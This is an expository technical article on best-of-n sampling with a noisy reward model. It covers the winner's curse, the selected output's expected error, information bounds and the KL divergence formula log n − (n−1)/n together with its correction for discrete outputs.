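# Best-of-n sampling with a noisy reward: how much error the selected output can carry

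## Picking the highest-scoring of n samples when the score contains error

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without training it further. The user or the surrounding software requests n outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It works with almost any model, but requires n times as much generation as a single answer, plus the scoring. Its weak point is the score, because no measure of an answer's helpfulness or accuracy is both perfect and easy to compute. An output can therefore rank first partly because its score is too high.

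### The procedure and its uses

Fix a prompt. The model's original distribution over outputs for that prompt is the *base policy*. Best-of-n then takes three steps:

1. Draw n outputs independently from the base policy.
2. Score each output with a *proxy reward*, usually the number that a trained reward model returns for it.
3. Keep the output with the highest score and discard the others.

A reward model is typically a language model retrained to predict, as a single number, how favourably people would judge an answer. The output selected in step 3 is random because each run draws new candidates. Its distribution is called the *best-of-n policy*. When n = 1, this is the same as the policy that generates the candidates.

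In an early large-scale example, *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a web browser, at first by imitating human demonstrators. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Their largest system drew 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise the same score, gave a smaller gain, with people preferring its answers to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. A possible reason, according to Nakano and colleagues, is that 64 separate attempts visit many more websites, and the reward model can compare their findings after the fact.

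Developers now apply best-of-n to agents, models that work through a task in many steps by running commands or editing files. Each output is then a trajectory, the full record of what the agent did in one attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the trajectories for each task, ran a small tournament between them and submitted the winner. This solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. A scorer that never erred, choosing from the pooled attempts of the benchmark's whole leaderboard, would have reached 98.9%. OpenAI's *Command line options* for its coding agent Codex lists a best-of-N setting that runs up to four attempts at a task. The code editor Cursor evaluates the finished runs of several parallel agents and recommends one. If those agents run different models, the candidates don't come from a single base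 policy, so the mathematics of best-of-n does not apply without changes.

The number of selections also matters. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, test a variant in which a second model picks among four or eight candidate actions at every turn, so one long task contains many selections. The limits derived in the following sections apply to a single selection among n complete outputs.

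### True reward plus error

The *true reward* is whatever one actually wants to be high: the correctness of a solution, say, or the verdict that a careful human judge would reach with enough time. The *proxy error*, or noise, is the gap between the two numbers:

proxy reward = true reward + error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this sum as their simplest model of how optimizing a score goes wrong, with the error independent of the true reward. The sign of the error is a convention. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the opposite one, so their learned reward is the true reward minus the error.

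An error that is the same for every output doesn't affect which one is selected, because adding the same number to all n scores doesn't change their order. For convenience, we can therefore centre the error by subtracting a constant so that its average under the base policy is zero.

Zero on average under the base policy does not mean zero on average for the winner. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.5, and a fair coin flip for each answer decides whether its score comes out one point too high or one point too low. One round of flips might give these invented scores:

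| Answer | True reward | Error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | −1 | 5.0 |
| B | 5.5 | +1 | 6.5 |
| C | 5.0 | −1 | 4.0 |
| D | 4.5 | +1 | 5.5 |

The four errors in this round cancel exactly, but B wins with a score one point too high, and A, the best answer, comes third. The four coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways, and in 15 of them the winner's score is too high. In the remaining case, all four scores are too low and A wins with an error of −1. The winner's average error is therefore 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875 points, although each answer's error averages zero. The winner's proxy reward averages 6.53, against 5.25 for an answer picked at random, but only 0.41 of that 1.28-point gain is a gain in true reward.

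The selected answer's error averages more than zero because the choice depends on the errors. With the other three scores fixed, an answer ranks first when its error is high and loses first place when its error is low, so its average error is above zero in the cases where it wins. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) illustrates it with an analyst who tests 2,000 genes for a correlation with weight change and reports the strongest. That correlation tends to be smaller in a replication study.

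The figure of 0.875 depends on the true rewards being close together and on the errors being unrelated to quality. If A's true reward were 8.5, A would win regardless of the coin flips, and the winner's error would average zero. If a reward model compresses the scale, scoring good outputs too low and bad ones too high, the winner's error can be negative on average.

### Fresh error and fixed error

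The coin flips are an example of *fresh error*, which changes at every scoring, so the same text can get two different scores. Language model judges have this kind of error when they sample their verdicts at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored responses to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between repeated scorings accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points for the same question. The average gaps between competing responses were only 0.19 to 0.36 points. The paper attributes the other 55.3% to differences in quality, but this probably overstates them, because any mistake that a judge repeats at every scoring would also fall into that share.

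Such a repeated mistake is a *fixed error*. A reward model whose weights no longer change normally returns the same score for the same text every time, so its error on a given text isn't random. The error looks random only because the text is sampled at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) notes in passing that a response's score is random because the response is a random draw. Suppose a reward model scores every long answer one point too high and every short answer one point too low, and the base policy writes long answers half the time. If length has no bearing on quality, the errors across the base policy's samples behave like the coin flips, and the winner's curse follows in the same way.

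Accuracy on average does not limit the error of the selected output. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model for choosing treatments that is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet its top-rated treatment has no effect, so all of the predicted benefit is error. The search in that example covers every possible treatment and ends where data are sparse. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that the error that matters in a reward model is its error on the output that the optimization selects. Best-of-n is a much weaker search because it can return only one of n samples from the base policy, and this restriction makes it possible to bound the selected output's error.

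Scoring the winner a second time distinguishes the two kinds of error. If the error is fresh, the second scoring draws a new error. In the example above, the second score would average 5.66, the winner's average true reward, while the first averaged 6.53, so the inflation would be visible. If the error is fixed, the second score repeats the first, and only an independent measure of quality can reveal the mistake.

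In both cases σ is the standard deviation of the error across samples from the base policy, with one proxy reward per sample. This differs from the spread of repeated scores of a single text, which is zero for a frozen reward model. When both kinds of error are present, their variances add, so a fixed part with standard deviation 0.6 and a fresh part with standard deviation 0.8 give σ = 1. Averaging sixteen scorings per sample reduces the fresh part to 0.2 and σ to about 0.63, but no number of scorings can bring σ below the fixed part's 0.6.

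Measurements on real judges suggest that the fixed part of the error is often larger than the part that varies between runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares three judge models. Running one judge ten times on the same material gave standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric, while the standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221. Some of that disagreement does not affect ranking, because one judge gives higher marks throughout, and centring removes that offset. However, mistakes that all three judges share do not appear in the comparison. Kwok and colleagues tested ranking more directly by measuring how often their verifier scored a successful trajectory above a failed one for the same task. Going from one evaluation to sixteen raised the rate from 74.7% to 77.4%, which still left more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.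 Combining scores on three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion.

Because σ is the spread of the error over samples, it depends on both the reward model and the base policy. With the same reward model that favours long answers, σ falls from 1 to 0.20 if the base policy writes a long answer only once in a hundred times. But when a long answer appears, its centred error is 1.98, about ten standard deviations above the average.

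### Divergence, information and tails

The usual measure of how far choosing among n samples shifts the distribution of outputs is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the new distribution from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution, and it is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a filter keeps only a set of outputs that has probability one quarter under the base policy. Every output in that set becomes four times as likely, so the divergence is log 4, about 1.39. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-n gives the general rule that the divergence for such a filter is the negative logarithm of the probability that a base-policy sample passes. For best-of-n, the divergence grows only about as fast as log n.

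All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the *nat*. Base-2 logarithms give *bits*, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. The filter's ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats are therefore exactly 2 bits, which is equivalent to halving the possibilities twice.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Formally, it is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginal distributions. A report of a fair coin flip that is always right carries log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats about the flip, and one that is wrong a quarter of the time carries 0.13. In best-of-n, the two quantities are the index of the selected draw and the full set of n errors. Always keeping the third draw, whatever its score, uses no information about the errors, and the error of that draw averages zero. Russo and Zou call the mutual information between a choice and the noise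 in the candidates "information usage", and they use it to bound the bias of the result.

How large the winner's error can be depends on how often large errors occur, as well as on information. A centred error is *sub-Gaussian with parameter σ* if the average of e^(λ × error) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ. Loosely, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ, for which the average equals that bound. The chance of an error above 3σ, for example, is then at most e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The coin-flip error of plus or minus one point satisfies the condition with σ = 1. At λ = 1, for instance, the average is 1.54, below the permitted 1.65.

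Errors that stay within a finite range are always sub-Gaussian for some σ, but σ can be well above the standard deviation. The two are equal for a normal error. For the base policy that writes one long answer in a hundred, the standard deviation is 0.20, while the smallest σ that meets the condition is about 0.65. Rare, large errors add little to the standard deviation, but picking the highest-scoring sample is likely to select them.

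With a single draw there is no selection, and the average error is zero. With four draws and coin-flip errors of ±σ, the average error of the winner reached 0.875σ, and more draws could never raise it above σ, the largest possible error. Normal errors have no upper limit, and each further draw adds another chance of a large one. How large can the winner's average error be for a given n and σ?

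## How much information the choice carries

The winner's average error can be large only if the choice carries a lot of information about the errors. Best-of-n limits this information because the choice is a whole number from 1 to n, the winner's position among the draws.

### The index of the winner

The index of the selected output is its position in the order in which the model produced the n draws. The *entropy* of the index is the average of −log(probability) over the values it can take, and it measures how uncertain the index is before any scoring. The entropy is at most log n, which it reaches when all n positions are equally likely. They are equally likely in best-of-n if ties are broken at random, because the draws are independent samples from the same distribution. For n = 16, the entropy is log 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, or exactly 4 bits, which means that four yes-or-no questions are enough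 to identify the selected position.

The mutual information between the index and the errors is what remains of this entropy after subtracting the uncertainty of someone who knows all n errors but not the true rewards:

information = entropy of the index − entropy of the index given the errors ≤ log n.

Equality holds when the errors alone determine which output is selected, as they do when all outputs have the same true reward, no two scores tie, and the rule always keeps the top scorer. If true rewards differ, an output with a middling error may win because it is the better answer, so knowing the errors leaves some doubt about the selected index. Randomness in the selection rule also leaves doubt. For a rule that picks at random among the m₀ highest of m pure-noise values, Russo and Zou calculate an information usage of log(m/m₀). Picking at random from the top four of sixteen therefore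 uses log 4, or 2 bits, compared with 4 bits for always picking the top scorer.

The choice carries less information when the true differences between the answers are known in advance, as the example of four answers with coin-flip errors shows. Answer A wins in 9 of the 16 equally likely cases, B in 4, C in 2 and D in 1. The entropy of the winner's identity is then 1.10 nats (1.59 bits), compared with log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats (2 bits) for four equal answers. The coin flips determine the winner, so the mutual information between the flips and the winner is also 1.10 nats.

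### How much more likely an output can become

The log n limit applies to the information the choice carries about all n errors, but only the selected output's error matters. Comparing the selected output's distribution with the base policy's gives a tighter limit.

An output's quantile u is the fraction of base-policy samples that score no higher than it does, so an output at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of them. If the scores are continuous, ties have probability zero and the quantile of a single base-policy sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for any such reward model because a quantile depends only on rank.

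The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n samples have quantiles of at most u. The samples are independent, so this has probability u^n, the starting point of the derivation by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Differentiating with respect to u gives the density of the winner's quantile:

n·u^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the same density in a worked example. The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u.

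With n = 16, an output at the top of the base policy's distribution becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely. Only outputs above about the 83rd percentile gain probability, and the median output becomes 2,048 times less likely. The lower 83% of the base policy's outputs supply only about 5% of the selected outputs. On average the selected output is at quantile 16/17, so it scores higher than a fresh base-policy sample 94% of the time.

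Because u cannot exceed 1, the factor can't exceed n. This cap does not depend on continuous scores, or on scores at all. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove it in a few lines for every rule that picks one of n independent samples:

1. Take any set of outputs that has probability p under the base policy.
2. For the selected output to be in the set, some sample j must be in the set and the rule must pick j.
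3. For a given j, the probability of this is p times the chance that the rule picks j when sample j is in the set, so it is at most p.
4. Adding up the n samples gives at most np.

Any method of choosing among n samples, including a tournament or a person's arbitrary choice, can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy writes an output once in a million samples, best-of-16 can return it at most 16 times in a million. If one in a hundred of the base policy's answers is long, the cap on long answers is 16%. If the reward model ranks every long answer above every short one, best-of-16 returns a long answer whenever at least one of the sixteen samples is long, which happens 14.9% of the time. So a reward model with a strong enough bias can come close to the cap when the outputs it favours are rare. When n is 100 or more, the cap for these long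 answers reaches 100% and has no effect.

*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses *max-information*, a worst-case relative of mutual information. Two random quantities have at most k bits of max-information if learning one never makes any value of the other more than 2^k times as likely. For the index of the winner among sixteen interchangeable draws, k is 4, because the scores can raise a position's probability from 1/16 to at most 1. Rogers and colleagues use the measure to correct significance tests that an analyst picks after looking at the data. Dividing the significance level by 2^k keeps the rate of false discoveries at the intended level. A test picked from sixteen equally likely candidates would have to pass at 0.31% instead of 5%.

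Mutual information and KL divergence are averages of the log ratio whose maximum is the max-information, so neither can exceed log n here. The KL divergence is well below log n.

### Deriving the divergence

The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners. It takes four steps to calculate:

1. Split the logarithm: log(n·u^(n−1)) = log n + (n−1)·log u.
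2. The first term is constant, so the divergence is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u over winners.
3. That average is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1. Integration by parts turns it into u^n·log u, which vanishes at both ends, minus the integral of u^(n−1), which is 1/n. The average of log u is therefore −1/n.
4. Substituting gives KL_n = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits.

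Neither the language model nor the reward model appears in the result. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) points out that rescaling the scores doesn't affect best-of-n as long as their order stays the same. Replacing a poor reward model with an excellent one changes which outputs gain probability, but it doesn't change KL_n. The divergence therefore shows how much room the selection had to improve the output, but not whether it did.

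Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, were early users of the formula. They gave it in a footnote as a way to calculate the distance of a best-of-n policy from the model that supplies the samples. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao presented it in their 2022 post for OpenAI as the exact amount of optimization that best-of-n applies, and several later papers also treated it as an equality. The formula is exact for continuous scores, but language models produce discrete text, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound for discrete outputs.

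When the error is drawn afresh each time a text is scored, a text has no fixed quantile, so the derivation describes each output together with its score. The distribution of the text alone shifts by at most the amount derived, and often by less. If the scores are purely random, the selected text has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary sample.

### Where the missing (n−1)/n goes

Suppose the user instead knows the score that marks the top 1/n of the base policy's outputs, and samples until an output exceeds it. Every output above that threshold becomes n times as likely, so by the rule for filters the divergence is exactly log n. This takes n draws on average, the same number as best-of-n. Hilton and Gao's post gives log n as the natural first guess for best-of-n because best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution.

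Best-of-n, however, stops after n draws even if none is in the top 1/n. With n = 16, the winner falls outside the top sixteenth with probability (15/16)^16 ≈ 36%. Within the top sixteenth, selection multiplies an output's probability by about 6 at the lower edge and by 16 at the very top. The log ratio equals log n only at the very top, and its average over winners is lower by (n−1)/n, which is 0.94 nats for n = 16 and approaches 1 nat as n grows.

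Resampling until an output lands in the top 16% has the same divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, but takes only about 6.3 draws on average. The threshold rule thus needs fewer samples on average for a given divergence, but it requires knowing the threshold in advance, and there is no limit on how many draws a single run may take.

The missing term also has an exact meaning in terms of the losing draws. Suppose someone who has not seen the scores learns that draw number 7 won. This tells them two things:

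- Draw 7 comes from the winner's distribution instead of the base policy. On average this is worth KL_n.
- Each of the other n−1 draws scored below draw 7. Learning that a sample is below quantile u is worth −log u, by the rule for filters, because a base-policy sample passes that filter with probability u. The average of −log u over winners is 1/n, so the n−1 losers together account for (n−1)/n.

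The index of the selected output contains log n of information in total. For n = 16, this is 4 bits, of which about 2.65 bits describe the selected output and 1.35 bits describe the rejected ones. The error of the selected output depends only on the first part, so the divergence, which measures that part alone, gives a tighter limit on the error than log n does.

### The surprise of the winner's rank

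A third way to count is by how rare an output as good as the winner would be without selection. A base-policy sample has a 1−u chance of equalling or beating an output at quantile u, and that output's *surprise* is −log(1−u). An output exactly at the edge of the top sixteenth has a surprise of 4 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes this quantity, in bits, as a general measure of how strongly a process steers towards preferred outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates it with someone who achieves the second-best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

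The winner's average surprise has a simple form because the surprise of a single base-policy sample follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses this change of variable for another proof of the formula for KL_n, comparing the largest of n exponential variables with a single one. The mean of the largest follows from picturing n light bulbs whose lifetimes are independent and exponential with mean 1. The first bulb fails after 1/n on average. An exponential lifetime has no memory, so the n−1 survivors are as good as new, and the next failure comes after a further 1/(n−1). The last bulb adds 1. The total is the harmonic number

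H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 16 the average surprise is 3.38 nats, or about 4.88 bits. This is more than the 4 bits needed to specify one of sixteen samples because surprise includes luck in the sampling as well as the effect of the choice. Even with n = 1, when nothing is selected, an output has an average surprise of 1 nat (1.44 bits), while the entropy of the index and the divergence are both zero. Rare rounds with an exceptionally good winner also raise the average. The average chance that a fresh sample beats the winner is 1/17, which would correspond to 4.09 bits, but the logarithm gives extra weight to rounds in which that chance is tiny.

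The three counts measure different properties of the same selection. The 4 bits of the index measure how much information the winner's position gives about all sixteen scores. The 2.65 bits of divergence measure the shift in the distribution of the one output that the user receives. An observer who sees that output and its quantile, but not the losing draws, gains on average 2.65 bits of evidence that it came from best-of-16 rather than a single draw. The 4.88 bits of surprise measure how high the winner ranks. Surprise should not replace the other two as a limit on information, because it is positive even when there is only one draw.

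In nats, the counts grow as follows:

| n | Index of the winner (log n) | Divergence (KL_n) | Average surprise (H_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.74 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 5.24 | 6.82 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 11.58 |

For large n, the divergence is close to log n − 1 and the average surprise is close to log n + 0.58. The gaps between the columns therefore approach constants and become proportionally smaller as n grows. The information in the index is more than twice the divergence at n = 4, but only a tenth larger at n = 60,000.

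### How slowly the divergence grows

Doubling the number of samples, n, adds at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the divergence, and each further nat takes about e ≈ 2.72 times as many samples. Reaching a divergence of D nats takes roughly e^(D+1) samples. Hilton and Gao give the example of 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. In the settings they had studied by 2022, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

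Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-n policies used between 8 and 512 samples, which gave divergences of 1.2 to 5.2 nats. Their reinforcement learning policies diverged by 1.8 to 19 nats, depending mainly on how strongly the training penalized divergence. Best-of-n would need nearly 500 million samples per prompt to reach 19 nats.

The shift is even smaller when measured per token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. The divergence of a whole output is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so best-of-16 on a 500-token answer changes the distribution by an average of 0.004 nats per token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study the case where the divergence per token stays fixed at δ while the length m increases. The number of samples must then grow as e^(mδ). At δ = 0.1, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples, and a 200-token answer needs about 485 million.

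A small divergence does not necessarily mean a small gain in score. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged best-of-n and reinforcement learning policies to be of similar quality at the same average reward, although the reinforcement learning policies had moved further from the original model. Hilton and Gao also describe best-of-n as more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning when the divergence is small.

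In theory, though, best-of-n does not always achieve the highest average score possible for its divergence. The policy that does so multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets the strength of the optimization. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous scores, best-of-n matches this policy only if scores under the base policy fall short of some maximum by an exponentially distributed amount. With any other distribution of scores, including a normal one, another policy with the same divergence has a higher average score.

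## Why log n − (n−1)/n is an upper limit on the divergence

The derivation of KL_n places each output on a continuous scale of quantiles, so no two of the n draws can tie. But a real language model has only finitely many possible texts for a given prompt and maximum length, so n draws can include the same text several times. Choosing between identical copies doesn't change what the user receives, so the distribution of the text shifts by less than KL_n.

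Beirami and colleagues cite six works that overlooked this difference and used the formula as an equality. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the 2022 post by Hilton and Gao, does require that there be no point masses, meaning no single output with a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because every output they can write has a positive probability. The correction, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, is that the divergence is at most KL_n for every prompt and every n. The formula was therefore safe to use as an upper limit, but anyone who used it as a measurement may have overstated the divergence.

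### Two outputs, one of them preferred

A very small example is enough to disprove the equality. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The divergence is then

log 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. As n grows, h shrinks to zero and the divergence approaches log 2 ≈ 0.693, which it never exceeds. At n = 16, best-of-n returns the worse output once in 65,536 runs. The divergence has practically reached its ceiling, while the formula gives 1.835 and keeps growing with n.

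The winner's chance of outscoring a fresh base-policy sample is n/(n+1) when scores are continuous. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, too, is only an upper limit in general. If a tie counts as half a win, the winner's win rate against a fresh sample in the two-output example is at most 75%, however large n becomes.

### Repeated draws of the same text

For a finite set of outputs, the exact probability of each one under best-of-n is easy to write down. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-policy sample scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Output y wins when all n draws score at most as high as y but not all of them score lower. If no two different texts have the same score, its probability is therefore

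F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Beirami and colleagues use, for another purpose, an example with three outputs whose base probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. With n = 16, the best output is selected with probability 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.815, the middle one with probability 0.185, and the worst almost never. The best output is then 8.1 times as likely as under the base distribution, well below the factor of 16 at the very top of a continuous distribution. The divergence is 1.49 nats, 0.34 less than the formula gives.

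The proof of the upper limit compares this distribution with the continuous one. The outputs divide the quantile scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as its output's base probability. The continuous density n·u^(n−1) rises across every interval, but all the points in an interval stand for the same text, so the actual policy multiplies that text's probability by the average density over the interval. Because x·log x is convex, replacing a varying density by its average can only lower the integral that defines the divergence. The sum over all the intervals is therefore at most KL_n.

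If each draw carried a random serial number, and the highest number settled ties between identical copies, KL_n would be the exact divergence for the text and its serial number together. The user receives only the text, but KL_n also counts the winner's tendency to have a high serial number. This accounts for the excess. In the two-output example with n = 16, about eight draws are copies of the preferred output, and the serial number accounts for 1.14 of the formula's 1.835 nats.

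### How large the excess can be

Beirami and colleagues bound the excess by 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws are the same text. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n draws, so this is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no output has a probability above δ, two draws coincide with probability at most δ, and the bound becomes

KL_n − true divergence ≤ 2n(n−1)δ.

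For n = 16 the right-hand side is 480δ. Suppose the model's likeliest answer is 100 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9. Then δ, the probability of the whole answer, is about 0.000027, and the formula is at most 0.013 nats too high. If the answer has only five such tokens, δ is 0.59 and the bound is too large to be useful. The bound also weakens quickly as n grows. At n = 512 it is 14 nats for the 100-token answer, which is more than the value of the formula itself.

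The true excess is often far smaller than this bound. Beirami and colleagues compared the formula with the exact divergence for sets of 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs, and found that the divergence levels off once n is about as large as the number of outputs. The following values, in nats, come from the exact probabilities above:

| n | Formula | 2 equally likely outputs | 10 equally likely outputs | 1,000 equally likely outputs |
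|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 | 3.17 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 5.23 |

Sixteen draws from ten equally likely outputs must contain repeats, yet the formula is only 0.10 nats too high, while the general bound would allow an error of 48 nats. For L equally likely outputs, the excess is roughly (n/L)²/24 as long as L is well above n. A few repeats therefore add little error. The formula is far too high when the selected output typically appears many times among the draws.

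In that case the excess has no upper limit. Let ε be the base probability of the highest-scoring output. Best-of-n cannot make this output more than 1/ε times as likely, because its new probability is at most 1. The same cap applies to every other output. An output below the top becomes at most n(1−ε)^(n−1) times as likely, and ε times this number is the probability that exactly one of n draws is the top output, which cannot exceed 1. The divergence is thus never more than log(1/ε), and subtracting this from the formula gives

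KL_n − true divergence ≥ log(nε) − (n−1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth using a sharper bound on the top output's contribution. With two equally likely outputs and n = 16, the simpler bound gives log 8 − 0.94 = 1.14 nats, which is the full amount by which the formula exceeds the true divergence.

The formula can be inaccurate even when the top output is rare. In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100 the best output hardly ever appears, so best-of-n mostly returns the second best. The divergence is 1.41 nats, close to log 4, while the formula gives 3.62. Best-of-n starts to return the best output regularly only when n approaches 10,000, and the divergence then climbs towards log 10,000 ≈ 9.2.

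### Mroueh's proof and tied scores

Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes that the set of outputs is finite and that no two outputs have the same score. Mroueh considers the second assumption strong and seldom met in practice, and gives a proof that doesn't need it. That proof starts from exponential variables with mean 1, which are the light bulb lifetimes from the previous section.

1. An exponential variable with value x lies at quantile 1 − e^(−x) of its own distribution. Replacing it by the reward at the same quantile of the base policy's rewards gives a random reward with exactly the right distribution.
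2. This replacement never reverses an order, so the largest of n exponential variables turns into the highest of n rewards.
3. The *data-processing inequality* states that putting two distributions through the same map, even a random one, cannot increase the divergence between them. A map can merge values that were distinct, but it cannot create a difference that was not already there.
4. The divergence of the winner's reward from an ordinary reward is therefore at most the divergence of the largest exponential variable from a single one. Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) turns the latter into the integral for KL_n.
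5. A further map leads from rewards back to texts, and the data-processing inequality applies again.

In the two-output example, the map in step 1 sends every exponential value above log 2 to the preferred output and every value below it to the other output. Merging the values into two outputs loses the 1.14 nats.

Step 5 requires that a single random map from rewards to texts be correct for both the base policy and the best-of-n policy. This means that among all texts with a given score, best-of-n must return each in the same proportion as the base policy does. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition. Preferring the shorter of two tied answers violates it, but the limit still holds because score and length can be treated together as a single finer score.

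The limit covers every rule for choosing one of n independent draws. The selected output can fall in a set with base probability p only if at least one draw does, so it falls there with probability at most 1 − (1−p)^n. Best-of-n with continuous scores reaches this maximum for every top-scoring set at once. It therefore concentrates probability as strongly as any rule can, so no other rule has a larger divergence.

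Mroueh also shows when the formula is exact. The set of outputs must be infinite, each reward must belong to only one output, and the distribution function of the rewards must be continuous and strictly increasing. Language model output with a fixed maximum length never meets the first requirement, although long text can come close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

Ties between different texts have the same effect as repeats of one text. Suppose a set of unit tests marks each program as a pass or a fail, 30% of the base policy's programs pass, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass. Even if all sixteen programs are long and different, the divergence is only 1.18 nats. As n grows, it approaches log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20, the divergence of drawing programs until one passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses that procedure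 under the name accept-if-correct, along with best-of-n for pass/fail verifiers.

Numerical scores can be almost as coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. The four answers came from several models and system prompts. Draws from a single base policy, as in best-of-n sampling, are likely to be more alike and could tie even more often. Many of these ties came from the scoring format. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, having the judge compare the two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%.

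### Estimating the true divergence

Calculating the divergence exactly requires the probability and score of every possible text, which is impractical for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the base probability ε of the selected output, a number that the model can calculate for any text. With q = (1−ε)^n, the estimate is

q·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−q)·log((1−q)/ε).

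The expression treats an output of probability ε as a single block at the top of the quantile scale and everything below it as continuous. Here q is the chance that none of the n draws lands in the block. The estimate is close to KL_n when ε is tiny and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large.

The expression is a proven upper limit when ε is replaced by the probability of the output that truly scores highest. The user normally doesn't know which output that is, so the practical version uses the probability of the selected output and averages the estimate over repeated runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is also an upper limit, and they found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. For three outputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 at n = 16, the true divergence is 1.49 nats, the average estimate is 1.53, and log n − (n−1)/n gives 1.84. A single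 run is less reliable, because the estimate is 1.76 when the best output is selected and 0.51 when the middle one is.

They tested the estimate on Gemma 2 9B with four prompts from the Alpaca dataset. The prompts were requests for the capital of France, a sentence rewritten as a yes/no question, the function of a computer motherboard, and three health tips. The reward was the log-probability the model assigned to its answer. For the two prompts whose answers varied little, including the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20. The new estimate stayed close to the proven upper limit, which they calculated using the top output's probability as estimated from 100 samples. Results were similar when the reward was brevity.

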